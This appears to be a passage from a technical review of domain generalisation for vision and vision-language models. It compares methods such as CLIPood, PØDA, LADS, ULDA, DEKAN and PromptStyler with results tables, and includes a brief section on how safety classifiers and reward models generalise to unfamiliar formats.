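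The score does not fully justify the names of the two groups, because an image can be in the pretraining data and still score low. Teterwak and colleagues chose 0.21 because accuracy starts to rise steeply there, and they admit that the choice is somewhat subjective. Choosing that value probably makes the contrast between the groups look sharper. However, the lower cut-off must also have removed some correctly labelled images, the ones that CLIP matched worst.

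All methods trained on the full source data, and only the test images were split. The reference model also trained on images from the target domain.

| Method | All five datasets: well aligned | All five datasets: poorly aligned | TerraIncognita: well aligned | TerraIncognita: poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot OpenCLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% | 36.8% | 4.5% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
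| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 42.9% | 16.0% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 58.9% | 18.5% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 24.9% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 63.5% | 19.9% |
| Reference model | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

CLIPood comes within about six points of the reference model on well-aligned images but trails it by 19 points on poorly aligned ones, where it does no better than the combination of two older methods, MIRO and MPA.

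Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones from the source domains. Their figures support a milder conclusion. CLIPood improves on zero-shot use by 5.7 points on well-aligned images and by 9.0 on poorly aligned ones, so the source domains help more where pretraining did worse. On PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of the zero-shot model's 160 errors on poorly aligned images and introduced 15 new ones. On well-aligned images it corrected 70 errors and introduced 179. Fine-tuning taught the model something about the difficult images but also introduced errors on images it already recognised.

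### Whether poorly aligned images are simply harder

A low score may reflect a difficult picture rather than a gap in pretraining. In most of the datasets, poorly aligned images tend to show smaller objects in busier scenes. For example, a poorly aligned picture of a car may show mostly old buildings, which would make it hard for any model.

The reference model helps to separate the two explanations, because it has trained on the target and should do worse on some images only if those images are harder. Its accuracy also drops by 15 points from one group to the other, compared with 28 for CLIPood, so difficulty could account for about half of CLIPood's drop.

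Much of the average gap comes from one dataset, TerraIncognita. Without it, CLIPood falls from 90.0% to 66.4% and the reference model from 90.4% to 74.0%, so difficulty could explain about 70% of CLIPood's drop. On the poorly aligned images of OfficeHome, CLIPood beats the reference model, 63.9% to 61.9%. On TerraIncognita, however, CLIPood loses 44 points and the reference model only 10. A model can therefore learn to recognise these animals from such pictures, but CLIPood did not learn to do so from pretraining or from the other cameras' images.

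The reference model is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it is also fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Some of its errors on poorly aligned images may come from the same gaps in pretraining, in which case the comparison overstates how hard the images are. Teterwak and colleagues also applied MIRO and MPA to DINOv2, an image model pretrained without text, and kept the split based on OpenCLIP's scores. On OfficeHome, DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the well-aligned images and 58.9% on the rest, almost the same gap as with OpenCLIP. Because DINOv2 uses no text, a poor match between image and text cannot directly cause its gap. The images may be hard in themselves, or the two models' web data may lack the same things, which is Teterwak and colleagues' explanation.

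Computing the score requires images and their correct labels, so a developer without target data cannot compute it for the target. A high average on PACS or OfficeHome is therefore weak evidence about a target with unusual images, and TerraIncognita is probably a better guide.

### Changes of style and changes of task

Dong and colleagues, whose comparison of methods for video and sound is in the section on invariance, also tested pretrained models that were not trained on the source domains. They used three versions of CLIP and two of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures and video. The trained methods in the table used video and sound.

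| Model | Actions in three kitchens | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version, zero-shot | 33.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters, zero-shot | 39.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters, zero-shot | 35.7% | 87.0% |
| Pooled training | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| Best specialised method | 64.9% | 71.0% |
| Oracle, trained on the target | 71.1% | 92.8% |

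When the domains differed mainly in visual style, CLIP came within two points of the oracle. The trained methods did worst on cartoons, where pooled training scored 53.4% and CLIP scored 83.9%. Cartoons are common in the web images CLIP was trained on. On the first-person kitchen videos, even the best zero-shot model was 20 points behind pooled training, probably in part because web captions seldom describe fine hand movements. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on these videos, so size alone did not help.

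The comparison does not show that a developer has to choose between pretraining and source data. The trained networks had also been pretrained, on ordinary videos of human actions, and CLIP and Qwen were not fine-tuned on the kitchens. A large pretrained model fine-tuned on the source kitchens might do better than both groups.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs, tested it on 33 other datasets and scored each dataset for how unfamiliar its images and class names were. The gain over zero-shot use shrank as this score rose, with a correlation of −0.76. Unfamiliar images alone had almost no correlation with the gain (−0.10), but unfamiliar class names did (−0.61). Many of these datasets therefore posed a new task as well as a new domain, which makes the test harsher than is usual in domain generalisation.

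Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet, because retraining it without them would have cost too much. Accuracy on sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a control model. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the procedure erased more than the styles. Existing fine-tuning methods did much worse on the altered model. Son and colleagues take this as a warning against methods that stay close to the pretrained weights, since these assume CLIP is already robust. Their own method trains the image encoder to recognise styles, then stops the classifier from using that information. They report clear gains on the more distant datasets and little difference on the others. Forcing the whole encoder to ignore style did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it destroyed useful pretrained features.

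Gaps can also arise between the parts of a model. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026), a model failed to recognise a concept that its image and language components each knew, because the concept was missing from the paired data used to connect them. The paper argues that scale alone will not solve the problem, since pictures and captions contain different information. In one example, two street scenes are almost identical to an image model, with a similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. A larger set of paired data would still cover more concepts.

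### Newer models

CLIP dates from 2021, and both it and Qwen2.5-VL are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models' training data probably covers many of the targets on which CLIP failed, so CLIP's scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. It is still unclear how well these models perform outside their training data.

Some targets, such as the output of future video generators, cannot be in any pretraining set because they do not exist yet. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested whether models could tell real videos from AI-generated ones drawn from nine sources. The best of those tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 63.4% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and changing the prompt made little difference. GPT-5.5 identified over 99% of the real videos but at most 4.4% of the fake ones,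 so it called nearly everything real. Stronger models have appeared since, but they will also face video from new generators.

In robotics, pretraining may cover what a robot sees but not what it has to do. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a robot controller built on a pretrained vision-language model, on 28 simulated tasks with 19 kinds of change. It was more robust to visual changes than ACT, a controller without that pretraining, but its success still often dropped. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to the data. Web images and text are plentiful but recordings of robots at work are comparatively scarce, so a controller can recognise a new object and still fail to handle it.

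### Safety classifiers and reward models

A similar problem arises when language models judge the output of other AI systems. A safety classifier, or guardrail, labels text as safe or unsafe. Most guardrails are trained on single prompts and responses, so the same harmful request falls in a new domain when it appears in the log of an AI agent that uses tools, or when it is judged under a policy written by the customer.

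In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that public guardrails were unreliable in unfamiliar formats. Each guardrail they tested had a calibration error above 30 points in at least one format, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by that much on average. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a response, a conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents, then fine-tuned a small 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail on them. The training rewarded similar internal representations for different versions of the same case. The guardrail's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with new log formats or new policies, and fell by only 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and responses.

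Most of this gain probably comes from better coverage. The agent benchmark's log format was new to the guardrail, but its training data included other agent logs. Better coverage is a harder way to explain the gains on unfamiliar policies, which ranged from 18 to 61 points. The model had evidently learned a good deal about harmful content in pretraining that its original fine-tuning had not trained it to apply to other formats.

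Models may handle a change of topic more easily than a change of format. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its classifier still recognised unsafe prompts on risk topics left out of its training. Pretraining on ordinary text would already have covered most of these topics.

Reward models, which score the answers of other models during training, show smaller gains outside their domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained one from specialists in three domains and tested it on other domains. Its accuracy on chat rose from 59.4% to 61.0%. On one test of creative writing it scored 65.0%, below the 67.7% of a model trained on the three domains together. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched a large pool of prompts for disagreements between reward models, had an independent judge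 settle them, and found systematic failures that fixed test sets can miss.

Whether more varied training data helps depends on what varies. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a predictor to judge from an agent's log whether the agent would succeed. When the training data covered two AI models instead of one, the predictor's probability of ranking a successful run above a failed one rose from 0.795 to 0.835 for runs by an unseen model, close to the 0.86 for familiar models. On unseen benchmarks, the predictor did no better than its pretrained encoder without the extra training, and sometimes worse, however many runs the researchers added. Unlike a new AI model, which attempts the same tasks slightly differently, a new benchmark also changes what counts as success.

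## The assumption that a text description captures the change

A developer who expects a particular condition but has no pictures of it can describe it in words. A carmaker with daytime street scenes might write "driving at night" and use CLIP to turn the phrase into a change in the daytime data. The physics-based layer described earlier handles only changes in light, but a phrase can in principle describe any condition. In the first section's terms, this is zero-shot domain adaptation, because the developer knows which target to expect.

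A phrase can replace pictures of the target only if four things are true:

- Someone can name the condition in advance.
- The words cover whatever makes the model fail there.
- CLIP has a matching direction, so that the step from "a street by day" to "a street at night" among its text vectors corresponds to the same change among its image vectors.
- Moving along that direction keeps the class. A bus at night must not turn into a truck.

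### How PØDA changes the style of features

Fahes, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *PØDA*, introduced a method of this kind for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. Their network is CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen, followed by a head that labels the pixels. They first train the head on the source images in the ordinary way, then continue as follows:

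1. They take the 256 feature maps that the encoder's first block computes from a source image.
2. They normalise each map and give it a new mean $\mu'$ and a new standard deviation $\sigma'$, with the same formula as in style augmentation.
3. They pass the altered maps through the rest of the encoder, which produces an image vector $v(\mu', \sigma')$, and compare it with the text vector $t$ of the phrase. The loss is
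$$L(\mu', \sigma') = 1 - \cos\big(v(\mu', \sigma'),\, t\big)$$
4. They start from the image's own means and standard deviations and adjust them for 100 small steps to reduce the loss. The result is one "night style". Repeating this for every source image gives as many styles as there are images.
5. They retrain the head on source features, each altered with a randomly chosen style, and keep the original labels.

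Here the phrase determines the new statistics, whereas in style augmentation they come from another image. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so that a value of 6 is one standard deviation above the mean. If the new mean is 1 and the new standard deviation is 0.5, that value becomes 1.5, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. This change preserves the pattern within the map, and Fahes and colleagues rely on this when they reuse the labels.

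### How much of the gain comes from the words

The main source was Cityscapes, a set of 2,975 training photographs of streets in clear daytime weather. The targets were real streets at night, in snow and in rain, and scenes from the video game GTA5. The score for each of 19 classes is the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the area covered by either. The table gives the average over classes, in per cent.

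CLIPstyler, an earlier method, uses CLIP to restyle the source images to match a phrase. For the noise column, Fahes and colleagues randomly shifted the means and standard deviations of the feature maps during training, without using any text.

| Target | No adaptation | CLIPstyler | Random noise | PØDA | PØDA after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18.3 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Snow | 39.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
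| Rain | 38.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 43.2 |
| Video game | 39.6 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 41.7 |

PØDA improved on the unadapted model in all four targets. In rain and in the game, however, random noise did just as well, and in snow it achieved about three quarters of PØDA's gain. The phrase clearly mattered at night, where it added almost four points even to the model already trained with noise, compared with only 0.2 in the game. Random shifts may be smaller than the shift darkness causes, while rain and game graphics may be close enough to daylight photographs for almost any extra variety to help.

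The wording made little difference as long as the meaning was right. Scores averaged 24.8 with five rewordings of "driving at night", such as "travelling by car after dusk". With six unrelated phrases, including "playful dolphins in the ocean", they averaged 20.5, which was still two points better than no adaptation. In the game, the unrelated phrases lowered the score from 39.6 to 38.2.

Fahes and colleagues also compared PØDA with SM-PPM, which adapts a model with one unlabelled image from the target. SM-PPM gained 1.5 points at night, 3.0 in snow and 2.5 in rain, less than PØDA in each case. But SM-PPM gained more than PØDA, 8.8 points to 3.7, when the source was the video game and the target was the real streets of Cityscapes. The two methods used different networks, and SM-PPM's started from a lower score, so the gains are not directly comparable. PØDA's phrase for the real streets was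 also only "driving", which does not describe how a photograph differs from a game.

In object detection on foggy streets, PØDA scored 47.3, ahead of a method trained on unlabelled foggy images (43.3) but only one point ahead of a method based on random noise (46.3). The absolute scores are dated, since they come from small versions of CLIP released in 2021. The comparison with noise is still useful because it shows that not all of the gain comes from the text description.

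### LADS: moving whole image vectors

*Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) alters the final image vector instead of the early feature maps. Its method, LADS, needs descriptions of both the source and the target, such as "a photo of a puffin" and "a painting of a puffin". A small augmentation network $g$, trained with two losses, learns to turn the vector $v$ of a photograph into the vector that a painting of the same bird might have.

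The domain-alignment loss compares the direction in which the image vector moves with the direction from one description to the other:

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(g(v) - v,\; t_{\text{painting of } y} - t_{\text{photo of } y}\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The class-consistency loss is high when CLIP can no longer recognise the class from the altered vector:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log p\big(y \mid g(v)\big)$$

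Here $p$ is the probability that CLIP assigns by comparing a vector with the class names. The network minimises $\alpha L_{\text{align}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{class}}$, usually with $\alpha = 0.5$. Dunlap and colleagues then train a linear classifier on both the original and the altered vectors.

In a test with 200 species of bird, the alignment loss was not enough on its own, as it would have been if one direction turned every photograph into a painting. A linear classifier trained on photographs alone was 64.3% accurate on paintings. Adding vectors altered with only the alignment loss reduced accuracy to 53.7%, because the altered vectors had lost much of what distinguishes the species. Using both losses raised accuracy to 66.2%.

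LADS helped more when the source data contained a misleading background. In the Waterbirds dataset, every land bird in training appears in a forest and every water bird on water. Dunlap and colleagues used CLIP to guess each picture's background, then moved the picture's vector towards the other background. On test images where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 71.8%.

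The next table compares LADS with CLIP used zero-shot, with the domain named in the text. The figures are accuracy in the unseen domains.

| Source and target | CLIP zero-shot | Linear classifier | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs to paintings | 54.4% | 64.3% | 66.2% |
| OfficeHome clipart to other styles | 91.3% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 57.3% | 49.6% | 52.0% |

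LADS beat the linear classifier by about two points each time, but zero-shot CLIP did better than LADS on the last two tasks. The OfficeHome result suggests that a developer could choose between LADS and zero-shot CLIP by comparing the linear classifier with zero-shot CLIP on source data. On the 28 of 65 classes where the linear classifier had matched or beaten zero-shot CLIP within the source domain, LADS was also slightly better than zero-shot CLIP in the other styles (92.3% against 91.4%).

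### One model for several descriptions

PØDA trains a separate head for each phrase, so a car would need to know whether it was raining before it could choose one. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Language-driven Zero-shot Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called ULDA that trains a single head for all the named conditions. It makes three main changes:

- PØDA pulls the whole scene towards one phrase, which can blur the differences between objects. ULDA also pulls each region and pixel towards its own text, such as "the bus in rain".
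- The similarities between classes, for example between a bus in snow and a rider in snow, have to match the similarities between the corresponding texts.
- While the head is training, a small extra layer uses the text vectors to correct the simulated features.

On real streets in fog, rain, snow and at night, the unadapted model averaged 36.4. PØDA averaged 40.7 with four separate heads, and ULDA averaged 42.5 with one head. PØDA with a single shared head averaged 39.7, the same as using random noise without text. Most of ULDA's advantage over separate heads came in fog, rain and snow. At night it was 0.4 points ahead (25.4 against 25.0).

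Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with SM-PPM for adaptation from the video game to real streets. They report a gain of 6.5 points for ULDA and 6.2 for SM-PPM, which saw one target image. But the score they use for ULDA, 42.9, is the one their main results give for the opposite direction, from real streets to the game. Their main result for game to real streets is 41.7, a gain of 5.4 points, which would be smaller than SM-PPM's.

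More recently, *Prmpt2Adpt* (Farrukh, Wali and colleagues, 2025) reran both methods on object detection in simulated drone images, with clear weather as the source. ULDA beat PØDA on all five targets by 1.5 to 2.7 points, with scores from 45.6 among falling leaves to 70.1 in dust. The paper's own lighter method scored 1.2 to 2.9 points below PØDA but adapted up to seven times faster. It also trains its final model on target images labelled by the adapted detector, an advantage that PØDA and ULDA lack. The results table has no unadapted version of the larger detector, so it ranks the methods without showing how much the phrases contributed.

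### Conditions that nobody names

A car prepared for night, snow and rain may still encounter smoke from a forest fire. One response is to ask a language model for more conditions to prepare for. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for difficult driving conditions, chose sandstorm and fire, and collected a few pictures of each from the web as a test. ULDA raised the score from 19.6 to 25.7 in sandstorms and from 10.1 to 19.5 in fire. Both gains are large, but 19.5 is still very low. The researchers also considered CLIP's scene understanding when choosing the two conditions, so the results may be better than they would be for conditions picked at random.

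In *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use GPT to generate the list automatically. GPT takes keywords that describe the source images, proposes ways the scene could change, and expands each into a phrase and then a full sentence. Nobody has to name the target, which makes the method domain generalisation. The list is still finite, and a language model is most likely to propose conditions that people often write about, so it would probably miss a fault peculiar to one batch of cameras.

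### Changes that words do not pin down

A phrase such as "driving at night" fits many different scenes, from a lit city centre to an unlit country road. PØDA handles some of this variety by deriving a style from each source image. When Fahes and colleagues used a single style, the score at night averaged 16.0, below the unadapted model's 18.3. Using ten styles raised it to 22.0, and using all 2,975 styles raised it to 25.0. But the variety in these styles comes from the daytime images, so it may not resemble the variety of real nights.

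Sensor noise and blur are harder to describe. "A grainy picture" does not specify how strong the grain is, or whether it forms dots or stripes. Even with a perfect description, PØDA could not reproduce the grain, because it applies the same shift and scaling across an entire feature map and so cannot add a speckle at one point or soften one edge.

PØDA's results by class fit this limit. In both rain and snow, it improved the scores for buildings and sky by 9 to 15 points, but the scores for poles, traffic lights and traffic signs all fell, by up to 4.7 points. This may be because small, thin objects depend more on fine detail. At night, however, the score for poles rose by 10 points.

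Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of text-driven methods in general, that they change overall colour and lighting but neglect blur, noise and damaged edges. They therefore add a second source of variation by blurring the features in several steps, then restoring them imperfectly with a network guided by the text. The detector learns to move the features of each altered object back towards those of a typical example of its class. The blur is a known transformation of the kind discussed earlier, so this part of the method helps only to the extent that real damage resembles blur.

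### Images that CLIP does not understand

In the digit test, the target was photographs of house numbers. CLIP identified which of the two collections a digit came from only about 20% of the time, and Dunlap and colleagues suspect that this is why LADS did poorly. If CLIP cannot recognise a condition in pictures, the text vector for that condition gives the augmentation network no reliable direction. Dunlap and colleagues advise against using LADS when CLIP is very poor at recognising either the classes or the domains. A developer can check how well CLIP recognises the classes on source images, but checking the target domain requires target images, which are unavailable.

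Retinal photographs probably pose the same problem. The mildest grade of diabetic retinopathy shows up only as tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A clinic can describe its camera as "handheld" and the disease as "mild", but a model trained on web captions may not connect either word to the right features. The class-consistency loss would not protect against this, because it relies on CLIP to recognise the grade.

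A small model can struggle to match images with even ordinary descriptions. Farrukh and colleagues found that a compressed version of CLIP matched drone images poorly with descriptions of place, time and weather. They had to fine-tune it on other collections of drone images with machine-written captions before they could use it to steer features.

### Descriptions that change the content

A description of a domain can also add objects to the image. When Fahes and colleagues gave CLIPstyler the phrase "driving in a game", it added what looked like an Atari game to the buildings. The labels still marked those pixels as building, so the head trained on images that didn't match their labels. This may be why CLIPstyler lowered the score when the game was the target domain, and lowered it by almost five points when the game was the source and real streets were the target.

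PØDA makes smaller changes, but its loss does not protect the classes either. The text vector for "driving at night" contains no information about which pixels are a bus. Starting from the image's own statistics seems to be what mostly protects them. When Fahes and colleagues started every map from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score at night fell from 25.0 to 8.6. Running more than 100 steps also lowered the score, even though each step is meant to bring the features closer to the phrase.

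Text-guided changes may improve accuracy even when they alter the class of some examples. Dunlap and colleagues tested LADS on a version of Colored MNIST in which even digits are red and odd digits blue during training, while the test colours are random. They switched off the class-consistency loss because CLIP is bad at recognising these digits, and many altered vectors then resembled a different digit. Accuracy averaged over the training and test domains still rose from 69.5% to 87.9%, apparently because the benefit of breaking the link between colour and digit outweighed the harm from the wrong digits.

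### Whether text vectors contain enough about the domain

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, raise a more basic doubt about steering by text. They had a model write captions for the images in PACS, including words about style such as "a cartoon of", and measured how much information about class and domain the image and caption vectors contained. The image vectors contained a good deal about both, while the text vectors contained information about the class but almost none about the domain. Text vectors from two language models that had never trained on images showed the same pattern.

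Lyou and colleagues use text to keep class meanings stable across domains. They fix one text vector per class, by encoding "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and train an image encoder to place images from every source domain close to the vector for their class. With CLIP's encoder, their method averaged 86.3% on the five photographic and style datasets in DomainBed, compared with 79.2% for the best of the earlier methods they list. On TerraIncognita, which contains camera-trap images, it scored 75.1%, compared with 63.3%.

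Language explains only part of the gain. With random vectors in place of the text vectors, a different network still scored 76.6% on OfficeHome, compared with 79.0% with text and 74.4% for the best earlier method. Much of the gain there comes from having a fixed point for each class and a loss that gathers images tightly around it. The meaning of the text mattered far more on DomainNet, which has 345 classes to keep apart. Random vectors lowered accuracy there from 58.3% to 36.4%.

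The same finding is a concern for PØDA and LADS because, if the vector for "driving at night" mostly represents driving, moving daytime features towards it may do little to make them resemble night-time features. LADS may be less affected because it subtracts one description from another of the same class, which should cancel much of the shared content and leave the difference in domain.

Lyou and colleagues did not test steering, however, and other results show that text vectors contain at least some usable information about domains. In PØDA, phrases about night beat unrelated phrases by more than four points. In LADS, the correct descriptions of the Waterbirds backgrounds gave 71.8%, while two pairs of irrelevant descriptions gave 67.8% and 56.2%. Lyou and colleagues' measure may also miss a small shift shared by every class, which could be enough to set a direction.

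The kind of domain may also matter. People mention night, snow and water when they describe a scene, whereas the PACS domains differ in how the picture was made. In similar cases, text descriptions added little, with a gain of two points from bird photographs to paintings and no advantage over random noise in the video game. A developer should therefore expect more from "driving at night" than from "an image from a different scanner", and should also train a version with random noise so that the two can be compared if target images become available.

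## Doing without source data as well: trained models or class names in place of images

PØDA and LADS use words in place of target images, but both still need labelled source images, and a developer may not have those either. Privacy law and commercial secrecy can prevent owners from sharing data, and Frikha and colleagues also mention that a very large dataset can cost too much to store or send, and that some data no longer exist. The owner may still be willing to release a model trained on the data. One of their examples is a group of factories that photograph defects in gas turbines, each under its own conditions. Federated learning, which trains one model across several sites without moving the data, would also protect secrets, but every owner must still have its data and take part.

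In the data-free setting, the developer has one trained model from each source domain. These models were trained on labelled images for the same task and may have kept the information that matters from those images. In the source-free setting, the developer has only a general pretrained model and the class names, so the result depends entirely on pretraining.

### Turning trained models back into images

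Frikha and colleagues' method for the data-free setting, DEKAN, trains a single network (the student) to copy the predictions of the source models (the teachers). It needs images on which to copy them, so it makes some:

1. Extraction. For each teacher $T$, DEKAN starts from images of random noise, gives each a label $y$, and adjusts the pixels of each image $\hat x$ to reduce
$$\ell(T(\hat x), y) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{prior}}(\hat x) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{stats}}(\hat x)$$
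The first term is low when the teacher assigns the chosen label. The second penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are rare in natural images. The third uses a record inside the teacher. Its batch-normalisation layers store the mean and variance that each feature had in the training data, and $L_{\text{stats}}$ penalises synthetic images whose features stray too far from them.
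2. Fusion. For each pair of teachers, DEKAN makes images that both assign to the same class. With a photo teacher and a cartoon teacher, for example, it looks for images that both label "dog". The feature statistics to match are now those that the photo teacher computes on the synthetic cartoons. Swapping the two roles gives a second set, so three teachers yield six mixed sets besides their own three.
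3. Distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities on that teacher's own images, and the average of both teachers' probabilities on mixed images.

The first two stages adjust pixels by following gradients through the teachers, so the developer needs their full weights, and a service that returns only predictions is not enough. The third term also requires batch-normalisation layers, which many newer networks lack.

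### What the missing images cost

Frikha and colleagues tested DEKAN on PACS and on four collections of digits, holding out each domain in turn. The table gives the average results and those for the most informative targets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Method | PACS | Cartoon | Sketch | Digits | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
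| Average of the teachers' predictions | 80.3% | 65.4% | 79.5% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 31.3% |
| Most confident teacher | 80.4% | 66.0% | 76.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% | 30.5% |
| DEKAN without mixed images | 80.9% | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 93.3% | 36.7% |
| DEKAN | 83.9% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 71.6% | 94.6% | 39.2% |
| Pooled training on the real source images | 86.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 98.2% | 50.1% |

On average, DEKAN beats every other method that has no data, and it comes within 2.3 points of pooled training on PACS and 3.4 on digits. But its gains are uneven, with cartoons accounting for about three quarters of its advantage on PACS over combining the teachers' predictions. On sketches, Frikha and colleagues credit the mixed images with a gain of 6.4 points over the version without them. That version did worse than averaging the teachers' predictions, though, and full DEKAN beats the average by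 only 0.7 points.

On MNIST, DEKAN is about four points worse than the most confident teacher. One of the source collections, MNIST-M, consists of MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, so its teacher could probably already classify the plain digits well, and distilling through synthetic images lost detail. A developer without target data cannot tell whether the target is more like MNIST or more like cartoons, and so does not know whether to distil the teachers or just combine their predictions.

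### What a trained model keeps of its data

DEKAN assumes that the teacher models have kept the information from their training data that matters for the target domain. Frikha and colleagues did not test when this assumption fails, but the losses suggest three cases where it might.

First, the student cannot learn to separate two classes that none of its teachers can separate. Suppose one hospital's model always assigns a probability of 50% to each of two lung diseases, while another's assigns 90% to the correct one. The student learns from their average, 70%, so the correct disease still ranks first. If both models always assign 50%, no synthetic image can teach the student the difference. A larger network might have learned it from the original X-rays, but the developer does not have them.

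The method can also fail when the teachers rely on the same spurious feature. Suppose technicians at both hospitals place a metal marker on X-rays of bedridden patients, who more often have pneumonia, and both models learn to use the marker. Both teachers will then classify a synthetic image with a marker as pneumonia, so the fusion stage may strengthen the shortcut. Frikha and colleagues hypothesise that images recognised by two teachers contain more of what is common to all domains. This is the invariance assumption again, and it has the same weakness when there are few sources. A model trained on the pooled X-rays would learn the shortcut too, but a developer with the real images could notice the marker and crop it out.

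Finally, the method can fail when the target is far from every teacher's source domain. In the student's feature space, the mixed images of most classes lie between the two source domains, not beyond them. House numbers are probably too far from both. Even a model trained on the pooled real digits classified only half of them correctly, and accuracy was another 11 points lower without that data.

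Sharing a model does not guarantee privacy either. DEKAN works only because a model's weights reveal something about its training data. Frikha and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record.

### PromptStyler: training on text and testing on images

Cho, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *PromptStyler*, need no task-specific model at all. They train a classifier on CLIP's text vectors and then give it image vectors. Because nobody names the target, the method has to prepare for many styles at once. It invents them as made-up words:

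1. It inserts a placeholder into the phrase "a S style of a", and represents S by a list of numbers that training can adjust. CLIP's text encoder, which stays frozen, turns the phrase into a style vector $u_i$.
2. It learns 80 such words one after another. For each new word, the style diversity loss is the average overlap with the earlier ones:
$$L_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j<i} \big|\cos(u_i, u_j)\big|$$
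The loss is zero when the new style vector is at right angles to all the others.
3. A style could also distort the class, so that "a S style of a dog" ends up nearer to "horse". The content consistency loss prevents this. If $z_{mn}$ is the cosine similarity between the styled phrase for class $m$ and the bare name of class $n$, then over $N$ classes
$$L_{\text{content}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_{mm})}{\sum_{n}\exp(z_{mn})}$$
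4. It combines every style with every class name, which gives 560 text vectors for PACS and 27,600 for DomainNet, and trains a linear classifier on them.
5. In use, CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the classifier labels it.

The whole training takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

The variety of styles seems to matter more than how the method learns them. With CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, PromptStyler averages 74.7% on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, and untrained random style words reach 72.8%. *DPStyler* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on bare class names averaged 70.9%. Adding new random styles in each training round raised this to 73.2%, close to PromptStyler's 73.3% when rerun for that comparison. Random noise had similarly matched PØDA's text-derived styles in rain and in the video game.

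### When text can stand in for images

PromptStyler assumes that text and image vectors are interchangeable for the classifier. CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of its space, which is known as the modality gap. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but rely on earlier evidence that a classifier trained on one kind of vector can work on the other.

A simple case shows how that is possible. Suppose every image vector $v$ equals the matching text vector $t$ plus the same offset $c$. If $w_k$ are the classifier's weights for class $k$, the score for that class is

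$$w_k \cdot v = w_k \cdot t + w_k \cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every picture. If it is also about the same for every class, the ranking of the classes does not change, however large the gap is. The method can fail when the offset depends on the picture. A night photograph of a coyote half hidden by bushes shows mostly bushes and darkness, so its vector may differ from the text vector for "coyote" in a way that no invented style reproduces.

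### PACS and TerraIncognita

PromptStyler's best-known result is 98.6% on PACS without any training images. It used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, and zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder already scores 98.5% when given "a photo of a" and the class name. The next table uses ResNet-50 throughout and adds two of the four locations in TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset. SelfReg and GVRT were trained on source images.

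| Method | PACS | TerraIncognita | Location 38 | Location 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class name only | 90.6% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| CLIP, "a photo of a" | 90.7% | 23.8% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| PromptStyler | 93.2% | 30.5% | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| SelfReg | 85.6% | 47.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% |
| GVRT | 85.1% | 48.0% | 41.8% | 53.9% |

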